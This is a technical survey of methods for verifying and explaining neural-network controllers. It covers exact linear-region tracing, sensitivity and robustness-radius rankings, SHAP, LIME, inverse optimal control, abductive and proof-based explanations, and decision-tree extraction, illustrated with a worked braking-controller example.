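A ReLU network is linear on each of a finite number of pieces of a single line through its input space. A program can compute all of these pieces, so no search is needed along such a line. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced a method for this called ExactLine.

ExactLine goes through the network layer by layer. On a piece of the line where the output of the earlier layers is linear, the input to each ReLU in the next layer changes at a constant rate. If that input is a at one end of the piece and b at the other, with opposite signs, it crosses zero at a fraction a/(a − b) of the way along. ExactLine cuts the piece there and moves on to the next layer. Once all the pieces are known, solving a linear equation on each one gives every breakpoint of the decision.

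For the braking controller at a gap of 3, let v run from 0 to 3. The argument of the first ReLU, 2v − 3, rises from −3 to 3, so it crosses zero halfway, at v = 1.5. The argument of the second ReLU stays at 2, so the range splits into just two linear pieces, which meet at v = 1.5. On the second piece, the score rises from −1 to 2 and reaches zero a third of the way along, at v = 2. For the controller on which bisection failed, the same procedure splits the range at 4.15, where N = 0.1, and finds both breakpoints, 4.05 and 4.25.

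Sampling can also miss breakpoints in real networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur used ExactLine to trace lines through the input space of the collision-avoidance network ACAS Xu. On one line, where the advice was otherwise "weak left", they found a band of "strong left" that did not appear in a plot of sampled points. By repeating this for many lines, they also found an area behind the aircraft where the network could advise a weak left turn towards an intruder on the left.

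The number of pieces along a line is at most on the order of dˡ for a network with l ReLU layers of d units each. This bound grows quickly with depth, but most units don't change state along a given line. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that ExactLine often takes seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. For three image classifiers, they found averages of roughly 2,600, 3,600 and 14,000 pieces per line.

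*SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) extended the method to flat slices, in which two features vary and the rest stay fixed. The tool of the same name stores each piece as a polygon and cuts it wherever a ReLU crosses zero. Computing 100 lines for each of the three image classifiers took 21, 183 and 616 seconds, or at most about 6 seconds per line. For ACAS Xu, eight slices had about 31,000 to 39,000 pieces each and took 10 to 13 seconds each.

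For comparison, they mapped the same slices with DeepPoly, which bounds a network's outputs over a region. With a slice divided into 625 cells, DeepPoly took 8 to 10 seconds but could not determine the advice in most of the area of interest. With 10,000 cells, it took 128 to 153 seconds and still gave only an approximate boundary. The exact method was faster and more informative on a slice with two features.

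The advantage shrinks as more features vary. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried higher dimensions and found that keeping track of all the faces of each piece took too much computation. Later methods moved more of the work to graphics processors. *SplineCam* (2023) computes the pieces and produces points that lie exactly on the decision boundary, but it typically works on a two-dimensional slice too, as *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) explains. *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (2023) reports a speedup of more than 20 times over earlier methods, although the number of pieces still grows exponentially with the dimension.

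Other algorithms start from one piece and move to its neighbours until they have listed every piece. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) surveys these algorithms and proves that even counting the pieces is computationally hard. Listing every piece is therefore unrealistic for a controller like Pensieve, which has 25 features, unless most of those features stay fixed.

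Exact tracing also requires a piecewise-linear network, but the controllers for three of the six benchmark tasks in Yang and colleagues' study use tanh, a smooth function. SyReNN also rounds numbers as it computes, so the corners of its polygons can be slightly out of place. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest a second pass with higher-precision numbers where this error matters.

The choice between tracing and verifier queries depends mainly on how many features vary. Tracing finds every change of decision along one line, for example as the closing speed rises while the gap stays at 3. A template can cover every gap from 2 to 4 at once, but gives only the point where the claim as a whole fails. Sotoudeh and Thakur propose using both methods, checking lines for counterexamples before calling a verifier that needs more computation. In a bisection on a nested template, each counterexample found this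 way can move one end of the range without a verifier query.

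## Measuring how much each input matters

The braking controller does not brake at a gap of 3 and a closing speed of 1. A breakpoint search can rank gap and closing speed in this state by sensitivity or by importance. The two rankings can disagree, and so can the other scores engineers use for this purpose.

### Sensitivity

Sensitivity is the largest change in output that a perturbation of a stated size in chosen features can cause. For one feature j, an actual state x̂ and a perturbation ε, it is

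S_j(ε) = max |N(x) − N(x̂)|,

where x runs over all states that differ from x̂ only in feature j, by at most ε.

A verifier only proves or refutes claims, so the search has to find this maximum by trying different values of t in the template "for every such x, the output stays within t of N(x̂)". The claim is false if t is below the maximum, because the state with the largest change is a counterexample, and true otherwise. The sensitivity is therefore the smallest t for which a verifier can prove the claim. Bisection is safe because the template is nested, meaning that if the claim holds for one t, it holds for every larger t.

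Suppose the gap reading may be off by up to 0.5. As the gap increases from 2.5 to 3.5, the first ReLU stays off and the score falls from −0.75 to −1.25. A search for t between 0 and 1 returns "proven" at 0.5 and 0.25 and "falsified" at 0.125, then converges on 0.25. If the speed reading may be off by up to 0.5 instead, the score stays at −1 and the sensitivity is 0, so the gap ranks first.

The order changes with a perturbation of 1. The speed can now reach 2, where the score is 0, so the sensitivity to speed is 1. The sensitivity to the gap is only 0.5.

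Yang and colleagues define sensitivity as this maximum in an appendix, but the search formula in their main text doesn't compute it. That formula varies a reference output y₀ and tests the claim that every output in the perturbed range is approximately y₀. It then returns the smallest distance from a breakpoint of y₀ to the original output. Suppose "approximately" means within 1, and the perturbation is 0.5. For the gap, the claim holds for y₀ between −1.75 and −0.25, so both breakpoints lie 0.75 from the original output of −1. For the speed, the claim holds between −2 and 0, so the distance is 1. The formula as written therefore gives a higher value to speed, which has no effect, than to the gap. An engineer should search over t instead.

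### Robustness radius and importance

The robustness radius is the largest perturbation of chosen features under which the decision provably stays the same, and importance is its reciprocal. In this example, the speed starts at 1 and the gap at 3. If only the speed changes, the controller brakes once the speed passes 2, so the radius for speed is 1. If only the gap changes, the controller brakes once the gap falls below 1.667, so the radius for the gap is 1.333. Speed therefore ranks first, with an importance of 1 compared with 0.75 for the gap.

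The formula that Yang and colleagues print for this search contains an error. It states that every input in a box around the actual input gives an output different from the actual output. No controller can satisfy this, because the box contains the actual input itself. A search with the printed formula would get "falsified" for every box size and find no breakpoint. The search needs the opposite conclusion:

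for every x that differs from x̂ only in feature j, by at most ε, N(x) ≈ N(x̂),

where ≈ means "the same decision", or "within the tolerance" for a continuous output. This template is nested too, and the largest ε that passes is the robustness radius. Yang and colleagues report different perturbation values for different features, which the printed formula could not produce. Their program therefore probably uses the correct form. Their terminology also changes. Beside the formula, "importance" means the distance itself, so a low value marks an important feature, whereas in their experiments it means the reciprocal.

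Earlier work on image classification used the same quantity. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) defines it for any set of features as the size of the smallest perturbation to those features alone that changes the prediction. Hsieh and colleagues estimated this size with an attack, which gives only an upper bound, because they considered verifiers too slow and their lower bounds often too loose.

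A ranking based only on upper bounds can be wrong. If an attack on the braking controller first found a braking state at a speed of 2.4, it would put the radius for speed at 1.4, and the gap would wrongly rank first with a radius of 1.333. To prove that one feature ranks above another, an engineer needs an upper bound on the first feature's radius that is below a lower bound on the second's.

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) compares single-feature bounds with the usual importance score for decision trees. The score, a rule of thumb that is the same for every input, averages how much a feature improves the tree at each split that uses it. A single-feature bound gives a range within which changing that feature alone is guaranteed not to change the output for a particular input.

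*Maximally Invariant Data Perturbation as Explanation* (2018) looks for the widest box around an input in which the output stays the same, and counts a feature as relevant if the box is narrow in that direction. The sides of the box depend on one another, so its widths need not match the single-feature radii. Smaller changes can also flip a decision when several features change together. In an example from *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), four features have radii of 3, 4, 3 and 5 separately, but the whole image is safe only up to 2.

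### Why the two rankings disagree

If a tolerance τ defines the decision, sensitivity and radius come from the same curve. Sensitivity is the height of the curve S_j at a chosen ε. The radius is the largest ε at which the curve is still no higher than τ. For perturbations of up to 1, the curves for the braking controller are

S_v(ε) = max(0, 2ε − 1) for speed and S_d(ε) = 0.5ε for the gap.

The two curves cross at ε = 2/3, where both equal 1/3. The gap ranks first for smaller perturbations or tolerances, and speed ranks first for larger ones. The radii are 0.55 for speed and 0.2 for the gap at a tolerance of 0.1, and 0.75 for speed and 1 for the gap at a tolerance of 0.5. If one feature's curve lies above the other's everywhere, that feature ranks first at every perturbation and tolerance.

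Yang and colleagues found that the same feature of Aurora ranked first in both importance and sensitivity. They call this agreement reasonable because important features tend to be more sensitive. The braking controller is an exception. An engineer can check how far the tendency holds by computing sensitivity at several perturbations and seeing whether the features' ranking changes.

When a threshold defines the decision, the direction of a change matters as well as its size. Widening the gap from 3 to 7 lowers the score from −1 to −3, which is a large change but moves the controller further from braking.

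### Choosing units

If the engineer records speed in units ten times smaller, a speed of 1 becomes 10. Reducing the weight on speed from 2 to 0.2 then keeps the controller's decisions the same. But speed now has to change by 10 before the controller brakes, so its importance falls to 0.1 and the gap ranks first. The breakpoint is still the same speed, written as 20 instead of 2. The problem arises only when the engineer compares changes in different features.

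One option is to divide each change by the feature's physical range. If gaps run from 0 to 10 and speeds from 0 to 3, the controller brakes after the gap changes by 13 percent of its range or the speed by 33 percent, so the gap ranks first. In a car park where gaps never exceed 3, the same change in the gap is 44 percent of its range, so speed ranks first.

The changes can also be measured against sensor noise. If typical errors are 0.5 in the gap and 0.1 in the speed, a reading would have to be off by 2.7 typical errors in the gap or 10 in the speed to make the controller brake. This is the right comparison for an engineer who worries about false readings, but it is little help in finding which real changes on the road would make the car brake.

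To compare features, the engineer can divide the change each one needs to alter the decision by that feature's standard deviation in recorded operation. The ranking then depends on the recordings. If gap and speed both have a standard deviation of 2, speed ranks first because it has to change by only 0.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.67 for gap. If the recordings come from steady traffic, where speed has a standard deviation of only 0.5, speed has to change by 2 standard deviations and gap ranks first. Speed may rank lower there only because the controller had few chances to react to it.

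Yang and colleagues rank Aurora's features by comparing unscaled changes. Their sensitivity tests apply the same perturbations, from 1 down to 0.001, to all three network measurements, even though these have different ranges. The ratio of packets sent to packets received goes up to 100 in some of their properties, while another measurement stays near 0 when the network is stable. Their retraining method normalises distances to avoid problems with different scales, and their rankings would have benefited from the same step. Without scaling, the radii still show where each decision changes, but whether one feature appears to matter more than another depends on the units.

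### Gradients, LIME, Shapley values and variance

Most published importance scores do not come from breakpoints. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) notes that scores can have different meanings depending on whether the method measures sensitivity or decomposes the function. The following table gives several scores for the braking controller at a gap of 3 and a speed of 1.

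| Measure | Speed | Gap | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance (reciprocal of the radius) | 1 | 0.75 | Speed |
| Sensitivity to a perturbation of 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | Gap |
| Sensitivity to a perturbation of 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Speed |
| Gradient | 0 | −0.5 | Gap |
| Linear fit to states within 1 in both features | 0.375 | −0.75 | Gap |
| Shapley values, baseline at gap 4 and speed 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Gap |
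| Shapley values, baseline at gap 2 and speed 2 | −1.5 | −1 | Speed |
| Share of variance, gaps 2 to 4 and speeds 0 to 2 | 24% | 62% | Gap |

The gradient is the slope of the output at the current state. If no ReLU switches on or off before the decision changes, the radius is the score's distance from the threshold divided by the size of the slope, so gradient and importance give the same ranking. At a speed of 1.6, the score is −0.8 and the slopes are 2 for speed and −1.5 for the gap, so the radii are 0.4 and 0.53 and speed ranks first by both measures. At a speed of 1, the first ReLU switches on before the controller brakes, so the two rankings differ. The slope for speed also jumps from 0 to 2 as the speed passes 1.5, while the distance to the breakpoint shrinks steadily.

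The weights in LIME's linear fit depend on how widely it samples. For the braking controller, the weight on speed is 0 if all sampled states lie within a third of a unit of the current one. The table gives 0.375 because it uses an unweighted fit to states spread evenly over a wider box. The width of the sample acts much like the size of the perturbation in a sensitivity analysis, but LIME averages over the sampled states, whereas sensitivity analysis takes the worst case. A small region in which the controller brakes may therefore barely change a LIME weight even when it determines the robustness radius.

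Shapley values, which the tool SHAP estimates, divide the difference between the current output and the output at a baseline state among the features. The method switches the features from their baseline values to their current values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. With a baseline at gap 2 and speed 2, the score is 1.5 at the baseline and −1 at the current state, so the Shapley values add up to −2.5.

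- If the gap switches first, the score falls by 1.5 to 0, and then the speed lowers it by 1.
- If the speed switches first, the score falls by 2 to −0.5, and then the gap lowers it by 0.5.

On average, speed accounts for −1.5 and the gap for −1. With the calmer baseline, at gap 4 and speed 0.5, changing the speed makes no difference in either order, so its value is 0. The baseline therefore determines which feature ranks first. Hsieh and colleagues observe that replacing features with reference values gives more importance to features whose current values are far from the reference. When the reference for an image is black, for example, the explanation tends to leave out a dark-coloured dog. Pensieve's 25 features can also be changed in about 1.6 × 10²⁵ different orders, so a program has to approximate the average.

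Variance-based global sensitivity analysis covers a whole operating range. In its simplest version, it scores each feature by the share of the output's variance that remains after averaging over all the other features. With gaps spread evenly from 2 to 4 and speeds from 0 to 2, the gap accounts for 62 percent of the variance, speed accounts for 24 percent, and their interaction accounts for the rest. If speeds run from 2 to 4 instead, the first ReLU is on throughout and speed accounts for 64 percent. A global score helps find features that hardly matter anywhere in a given range, but it doesn't identify what would change the decision in a particular state.

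Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, recommend using global and local methods together. An engineer would start with a global analysis to find the dominant inputs and check that the overall behaviour is physically plausible, then use local methods on critical failures or unusual cases. They also warn that explanation methods often struggle with strongly correlated inputs and with systems that change over time. Both conditions apply to controllers. For example, most of the past values in Aurora's input reappear in its next input, one place further back. Changing a single old value while keeping everything else fixed may create a history that no network produces. This problem affects single-feature breakpoints as much as the other scores, unless the precondition excludes such histories.

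Shapley values and variance shares do not depend on units, because converting a feature also converts its baseline or range. But the engineer has to choose that baseline or range, and the choice can reverse the ranking of features, just as the choice of units can for measures that depend on them.

Hsieh and colleagues use robustness radii to test other importance scores. If a score picks out the right features, a small perturbation of those features alone should change the decision, while a perturbation of only the other features should have to be large. At a gap of 3 and a speed of 1, the gradient picks the gap, but changing the decision takes a change of 1.333 in the gap alone and only 1 in the speed alone, so the gradient fails the test. For longer rankings, Hsieh and colleagues repeat the measurement with the top feature, the top two and so on, and summarise the results by the area under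 a curve. The test favours rankings built from radii, so it cannot establish which definition of importance is best, but it does show whether a gradient or a LIME weight can replace a breakpoint when a verifier would take too long.

### What a controller appears to minimise

All of these scores describe how one output depends on one input vector. Porcari, Materassi and Formentin (2025), in *eXplainable AI for data driven control*, argue that this overlooks the feedback between a controller and its system. Their method describes a controller by the trade-off it makes over time. It assumes that the controller behaves as if it were minimising a cost of the form

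Σ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu),

where x is the deviation of the state from its target and u is the action. The matrix Q holds the penalties for deviations and R the penalties for control effort. Finding the weights from the behaviour is called inverse optimal control.

The engineer first records runs of the closed loop around one operating point and, if necessary, fits a linear model of the system to them. A program then searches for the Q and R whose optimal controller would reproduce the recorded states with the smallest squared error. A large weight on a variable in Q suggests that the controller acts to keep that variable near its target. Only the ratio of Q to R matters, since doubling both leaves the best action unchanged.

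Porcari and colleagues tested the method on model predictive controllers, which plan several steps ahead, carry out the first action and then plan again. These controllers have known weights, against which the recovered weights can be checked. The first system had two state variables with true weights of 0.3 and 0.1, and weights of 1 on both inputs. From 30 noisy runs of 30 steps each, the method recovered 0.265 and 0.112 for a controller that planned 10 steps ahead. For one that planned 5 steps ahead, it recovered only 0.014 and 0.041, which ranked the second variable above the first.

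They do not regard the second result as a failure. The recovered weights reproduced the controller's runs more closely than the true weights did, which suggests that planning only 5 steps ahead made the controller behave as if it had other priorities. This is useful because an engineer who read the weights in the controller's settings would expect the opposite ranking. But a learned controller has no true weights to compare with, so the only check is how well the recovered cost function reproduces the runs.

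The second test, on an inverted pendulum, shows that the weights can be hard to interpret. The controller's true weights were 1,000 on the angle, 100 on the angular speed and 1 on the input. Near the upright position, the method recovered 11.7 for the angle, 28.3 for the angular speed and 18.2 for the term that links them. The product of the first two almost exactly equals the square of the third, so the recovered cost function penalises practically only one weighted sum of angle and angular speed. The separate weights are therefore a poor guide to which variable matters more. When Porcari and colleagues forced the linking term to be zero, they obtained 63.9 for the angle and 49.0 for the angular speed, which reverses the ranking. The version with the linking term followed the recorded runs more closely.

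Units affect these weights even more than they affect importance, because the cost contains squares. Recording a variable in units ten times smaller divides its weight by a hundred.

Neither test involved a learned controller. The method also relies on a linear approximation around the operating point, and the optimal controller for such a cost function changes its action gradually with the state. The method can describe how strongly a controller corrects small deviations, but it cannot find a threshold where the controller switches to another kind of action, so the engineer still needs a breakpoint search.

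### Fuzzy rules as an explanation

In *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, Yin, Lam and Watson (2026) approximate a controller with rules such as "if the angular speed is positive and the angle is neutral, then apply this force". The rules are fuzzy, so a state can fit several of them to different degrees. Each rule has a linear formula for the action, and the approximation averages these formulas, weighting each by how well the state fits its rule.

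Salience measures a feature's importance as its average slope in the rules' formulas. The average covers a set of sampled states and gives more weight to the rules that fit each state better. Unlike a radius, salience has a sign, so it shows whether a feature tends to raise or lower the action. However, positive and negative slopes can cancel out in the average.

Salience also leaves out changes that come from moving between rules. Suppose one rule sets the output to 0 at low speed and another sets it to 1 at high speed. Neither formula has a slope, so the salience of speed is 0, although speed alone determines the output. Trained rules will rarely be this extreme, but an engineer should read the rules together with the scores.

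Yin and colleagues train the approximation in three steps to explain decisions around one state. They fit it to the controller's actions near that state, add samples from the whole state space, and then adjust it until it moves the system along nearly the same path as the controller. They tested this method at 50 states of an inverted pendulum, where the controller applied forces of up to about 20,000 in either direction.

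| Approximation | Error in the force | Error in the resulting angle |
|---|---|---|
| One set of rules for all states | 102.6 | 0.0228 |
| Local rules, after step 1 | 5.0 | 0.0247 |
| Local rules, after step 2 | 8.2 | 0.0034 |
| Local rules, after step 3 | 2.5 | 0.0012 |

Step 1 made the error in the force twenty times smaller than with a single set of rules, but the error in the angle did not improve. The pendulum soon leaves the region where the local rules are accurate. An approximation can therefore match individual decisions closely without reproducing the controller's behaviour in the closed loop. This also matters for LIME, which is fitted only to individual decisions. However, the pendulum's controller was itself built from fuzzy rules, which probably made it easy for other fuzzy rules to imitate.

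The second test used a learned controller, a neural network that steers a small wheeled robot around three obstacles. Yin and colleagues compared their method with SHAP, LIME and MAPLE in 100 local regions on each of four maps. One measure was faithfulness, the correlation between a feature's score and its estimated contribution to the output. Their method averaged between 0.61 and 0.67 across the maps, SHAP between 0.54 and 0.59, and LIME between 0.45 and 0.52. On the third map, their method led SHAP by only 0.02, while both methods' scores varied by about 0.15 from region to region.

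The approximations differed much more in how well they fit. The fuzzy rules accounted for 74 to 80 percent of the variation in the controller's output, while LIME's linear formula accounted for only 24 to 29 percent. Because LIME's formula fit so poorly, its weights are weak evidence about what the robot's controller does.

Even the better fit describes a simplified version of the decision. The controller takes 14 numbers as input, but the explanations use five features computed from them: the distance and direction of the target, the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, and the robot's speed. They explain how sharply the robot turns, but not whether it turns left or right. Two states can have the same five features while the other two obstacles are in different places. The controller may then act differently, and none of the five scores can show why.

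## Mapping where a decision holds and whether it changes in the expected direction

An importance score summarizes the area around one state with a single number per feature. A decision boundary map gives more detail by showing which decision each combination of two features leads to. Yang and colleagues draw this map by searching for breakpoints over a grid of two parameters and fitting a curve through the results.

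### From breakpoints to a boundary

The braking controller is small enough to derive its boundary directly. When the gap d is above 1 and 2v is above d, both ReLUs are on and the score is

N = (2v − d) − 0.5(d − 1) = 2v − 1.5d + 0.5.

The boundary is where this equals zero, at v = 0.75d − 0.25. If d is above 1 but 2v is not above d, the score is −0.5(d − 1), which is negative, so there is no boundary there. At gaps of 1 or less, the second ReLU is off and the controller brakes as soon as 2v exceeds d, so the boundary is v = 0.5d. The two lines meet at a gap of 1 and a speed of 0.5, where the boundary bends.

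A search at gaps of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 finds breakpoints at speeds of 0, 0.5, 1.25, 2 and 2.75. The best-fitting straight line is v = 0.7d − 0.1, which puts the boundary at 0.6 for a gap of 1, although the controller already brakes above 0.5. Joining neighbouring points with straight segments gives the exact boundary here only because the bend falls on a grid point. With gaps of only 0, 2 and 4, the first segment would put the boundary at 0.625 for a gap of 1.

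Neither method proves anything about the gaps between grid points. A faulty network might brake at very low speeds when the gap is between 2.4 and 2.6, and searches at gaps of 2 and 3 would not find this. An engineer can close the hole by searching on strips instead of single gaps, with two templates for each strip:

- "At any gap from 2 to 3, the controller does not brake at any speed up to s." This holds up to s = 1.25.
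- "At any gap from 2 to 3, the controller brakes at every speed from s to 3." This holds once s is above 2.

The decision is now certain everywhere in the strip except at speeds between 1.25 and 2. Over gaps from 1 to 4 and speeds from 0 to 3, strips of width 1 leave the decision uncertain over 25 percent of the map. Strips of width 0.1 reduce this to 2.5 percent but require about 660 queries for a precision of 0.01.

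Some templates fill in the space between grid points without extra queries. The claim "at every gap of at least g, the controller does not brake at any speed up to s" gets easier to satisfy as g rises or s falls. A proof for one pair of values therefore covers every larger g and smaller s, and a refutation covers every smaller g and larger s. But the template also determines part of the map's shape, because the highest s that passes cannot fall as g rises, whatever the network does. Yang and colleagues' safety map of Aurora uses a template of this kind, so the template, not Aurora's behavior, determines the direction in which the map's boundary slopes.

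### Tests of expected direction

People who know a system often expect a decision to change in one direction only. For example, a congestion controller should become more likely to lower its rate as the network worsens. In the intuitiveness examination by Yang and colleagues, the engineer steps a template's parameter through a range and counts the breakpoints. The controller passes if there is at most one.

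Every controller, even one with random weights, passes on a nested template. A second breakpoint would require the answer to change back, which nesting rules out.

Suppose that, at a gap of 3, a faulty version of the braking controller brakes at speeds between 1 and 1.2, does not brake between 1.2 and 2, and brakes again above 2. The nested template "it does not brake at any speed up to s" has one breakpoint, at 1, so the faulty controller passes. The moving-point template "it does not brake at speed s" has breakpoints at 1, 1.2 and 2, so the controller fails, as it should. All four tests that Yang and colleagues ran on Aurora used nested templates. The four passes are therefore not evidence that Aurora behaves as expected, although the positions of the breakpoints may still be useful.

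The test with a moving point counts changes but ignores their direction, so a controller that brakes only below a speed of 2 would pass. It can also miss a narrow braking region between test points. Moving windows cover every speed, but the claim "it does not brake here" is false both in windows where the controller always brakes and in windows where it only sometimes brakes. To distinguish them, the engineer would have to repeat the scan with the claim "it always brakes here".

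Comparing two nested searches takes fewer queries. At a gap of 3 and speeds from 0 to 4, one search finds the highest s for which the controller does not brake at any speed up to s. The other finds the lowest s for which it brakes at every speed from s to 4. Both searches give 2 for the original controller, so it switches once, from not braking to braking. They give 1 and 2 for the faulty controller, and the difference reveals the fault. At a precision of 0.01, the two searches take 22 queries and cover every speed, although the decision could still switch back and forth within an interval narrower than 0.01.

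All of these tests hold the gap at 3. Monotonicity is a stronger claim that covers every gap at once:

for all d, v and v′, if v ≤ v′ then N(d, v) ≤ N(d, v′).

Because the claim compares two outputs, a verifier needs two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs.

For a ReLU network, the engineer can prove monotonicity from the slopes instead. The braking score's slope in speed is 2 when the first ReLU is on and 0 when it is off, so a higher speed never lowers the score. Its slope in the gap is 0, −0.5, −1 or −1.5, depending on which ReLUs are on, so a wider gap never raises the score. In a larger network, a program can bound the slopes over a region and split the region if the bounds allow both positive and negative slopes.

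Requiring the score to be monotonic can be stricter than an engineer needs. A drop in the score from −0.5 to −0.8 as the speed rose would violate this requirement, even though the controller would not brake at either speed. The engineer can instead check that if the controller brakes at speed v, it also brakes at every higher speed. This check also needs two copies of the network, but every counterexample is a pair of states in which the controller brakes at the lower speed but not at the higher one.

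### Features that settle the decision

Pensieve's 25 features form 300 pairs, so an engineer cannot look at a map of every pair. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, look for a small set of features whose current values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. This set is called an abductive explanation, and it is minimal if no feature can be removed without losing this guarantee.

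The basic algorithm starts with every feature fixed, then frees them one at a time. After freeing each feature, it uses a solver to check whether the decision could now change. If it could, the algorithm fixes that feature again. It makes one solver call per feature.

Suppose the braking controller operates at gaps from 0 to 10 and speeds from 0 to 3, and the current state is a gap of 5 and a speed of 0. If the algorithm frees the gap first, the explanation is "the speed is 0", because the controller does not brake at that speed whatever the gap. If it frees the speed first, the explanation is "the gap is 5", because at that gap the controller would brake only above a speed of 3.5, which is outside its operating range. Both explanations are minimal, and which one the engineer sees depends on the order in which the algorithm frees the features.

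The method is less useful at a gap of 3 and a speed of 1. Freeing either feature allows the controller to brake, so the explanation is the whole state. The method can only free a feature over its full range or fix it at one value.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the algorithm on 12 data sets with 9 to 32 features, using networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. On average, the explanations kept 60.5 percent of the features and took less than a second to compute with the faster of two types of solver. For 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, they kept 64 percent of the pixels and took about 53 seconds. When the algorithm processed the pixels from the top left to the bottom right, it kept mainly the bottom of the image. An order that started far from the centre gave a different explanation of the same decision.

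Looking for the smallest explanation instead is much harder. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares the difficulty of such problems for several kinds of model. For ReLU networks, checking whether a given set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete, about as hard as proving a property in general. Deciding whether a sufficient set of a given size exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which experts believe to be harder still. Even with instant answers from a verifier, a program might have to try exponentially many sets. In practice, Ignatiev and colleagues could not find a smallest explanation for any digit image within an hour.

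A single decision can also have a huge number of minimal explanations. Suppose a controller has 25 yes-or-no features and acts whenever at least 13 of them are on. If all 25 are on, any 13 of them form a minimal explanation, so the decision has 5,200,300 minimal explanations.

Bassan and colleagues prove that there is only one minimal set of features that suffices in every state, not just the current one, so the order of the features no longer matters. A program can find this set with one verifier query per feature. Features outside the set never affect any decision, so this is a good way to find inputs that a controller ignores. Their proofs are for yes-or-no features, though they report that many of the results carry over to real-valued ones.

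### Regions derived from a proof

An explanation can cover more states if it describes how features relate to each other instead of fixing their values. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) define a space explanation as any formula that guarantees the decision for every input satisfying it, and they derive such formulas from proofs.

For the braking controller, the solver receives two sets of constraints. One contains the current state, d = 3 and v = 1. The other contains the network and the condition that it brakes. The solver proves that the two sets contradict each other, then uses the proof to build a formula called a Craig interpolant. This formula uses only the features, follows from the current state and contradicts the second set. Every state that satisfies it therefore leads to the same decision as the current state.

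The region depends on the proof. In one short proof, 2v is at most d, so the first ReLU is off and the score cannot be above 0. This gives the explanation "the speed is at most half the gap". Another proof uses the formula for when both ReLUs are on, and gives "the gap is at least 1 and the speed is at most 0.75d − 0.25". At a gap of 3, the second explanation covers speeds up to 2, the exact boundary, while the first stops at 1.5. But the first also covers gaps below 1. Labbaf and colleagues likewise often found that different settings produced regions that overlapped without one containing the other.

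They compared three kinds of explanation on a network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 features and has one hidden layer of 50 units. The table gives averages per patient.

| Explanation | Features no longer fixed at one value | Conditions in the explanation | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| An interval for each feature | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
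| Region from a proof | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

The proof-based region is the fastest to compute but the hardest to read, since few people could make sense of 51 inequalities. Removing every redundant condition cut the inequalities to 6.4 but raised the time to about 8 seconds. For a network with three hidden layers, the same reduction did not finish 50 explanations within two hours. The method scales well to many inputs because it needs only one query, but its running time grew quickly when Labbaf and colleagues added layers to the network.

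To make the results easier to read, they also fixed all but two features and derived a region for that pair. The result resembles a decision boundary map, but the solver has proven the decision for every point inside the region. The decision for points outside it is unproven, because the region may not reach the boundary.

### Explaining a whole run

A crash usually results from many decisions in a row, so explaining only one of them may miss the cause. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) explains complete runs of a simulated car that a neural network steers past obstacles. Its explanations are sets of obstacles instead of features. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set that reproduces the crash when all other obstacles are removed, and a necessary explanation is a minimal set whose removal prevents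 that crash.

In their example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 does not prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, although those two alone would not have caused it. The braking controller has the same structure at a gap of 5 and a speed of 0. Either value alone guarantees that it does not brake, so both have to change before it does. An engineer who had seen only the explanation "the gap is 5" might wrongly expect a smaller gap to be enough to make it brake.

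The guarantees are weaker than those of an abductive explanation. Yaacov and colleagues test a sufficient set only on a track without the other obstacles. A new obstacle elsewhere could make the car steer differently and miss obstacle 6, so each new scene needs its own simulation. Their definition of a necessary explanation also requires only that removing its obstacles prevents the original type of crash, even if the car then hits a different obstacle.

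The method has the advantage of needing only a simulator, not access to the network. It first tries removing 50 random sets of obstacles. It then ranks the obstacles, putting first those that belonged to the smallest sets whose removal changed the outcome, and removes them in that order until the outcome changes. Finally, it puts back any obstacle whose removal was not needed. On one short, narrow track with 15 obstacles, this took 161 simulation runs on average, compared with 442 for trying all sets in order of size. With 19 obstacles, the figures were 2,076 and 2,816. The ranking reduced the number of runs in every setting, but in a second, more realistic simulator it sometimes did so by only about 5 percent.

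### Thresholds in decision trees

Thresholds are easy to find in a decision tree because each node tests a condition, such as "the speed is at most 2", and the result determines which node comes next. If the tree is the controller, its split values are the controller's own thresholds.

dtControl is a tool that builds trees for controllers in the form of lookup tables, which other software computes from a model of the system. Jüngermann, Křetínský and Weininger (2023), in *Algebraically explainable controllers*, applied it to a cruise controller that must keep a safe distance from the car in front. Its table lists the safe accelerations for 320,523 states and takes up more than 400 megabytes. The tree has to reproduce the table exactly, and dtControl checks every entry.

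When each condition tested only one variable, the tree needed 869 nodes, too many to follow. Allowing weighted sums of variables reduced it to 369 nodes, and allowing squares and products reduced it to 37. One of the quadratic conditions matched the formula a person would derive from the physics of braking, apart from a constant. Jüngermann and colleagues then reduced the tree to five decision nodes by also changing how the tool chooses its conditions. The smaller trees are easier to understand as a whole, but a quadratic condition does not give a single speed at which the decision changes.

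When dtControl could keep just one safe action per state, it produced an even smaller tree, with three nodes, that slows the car down until it reaches its minimum speed. This tree is safe and easy to explain but useless, because it describes a different controller from the one in the table, which lets the driver choose any safe action.

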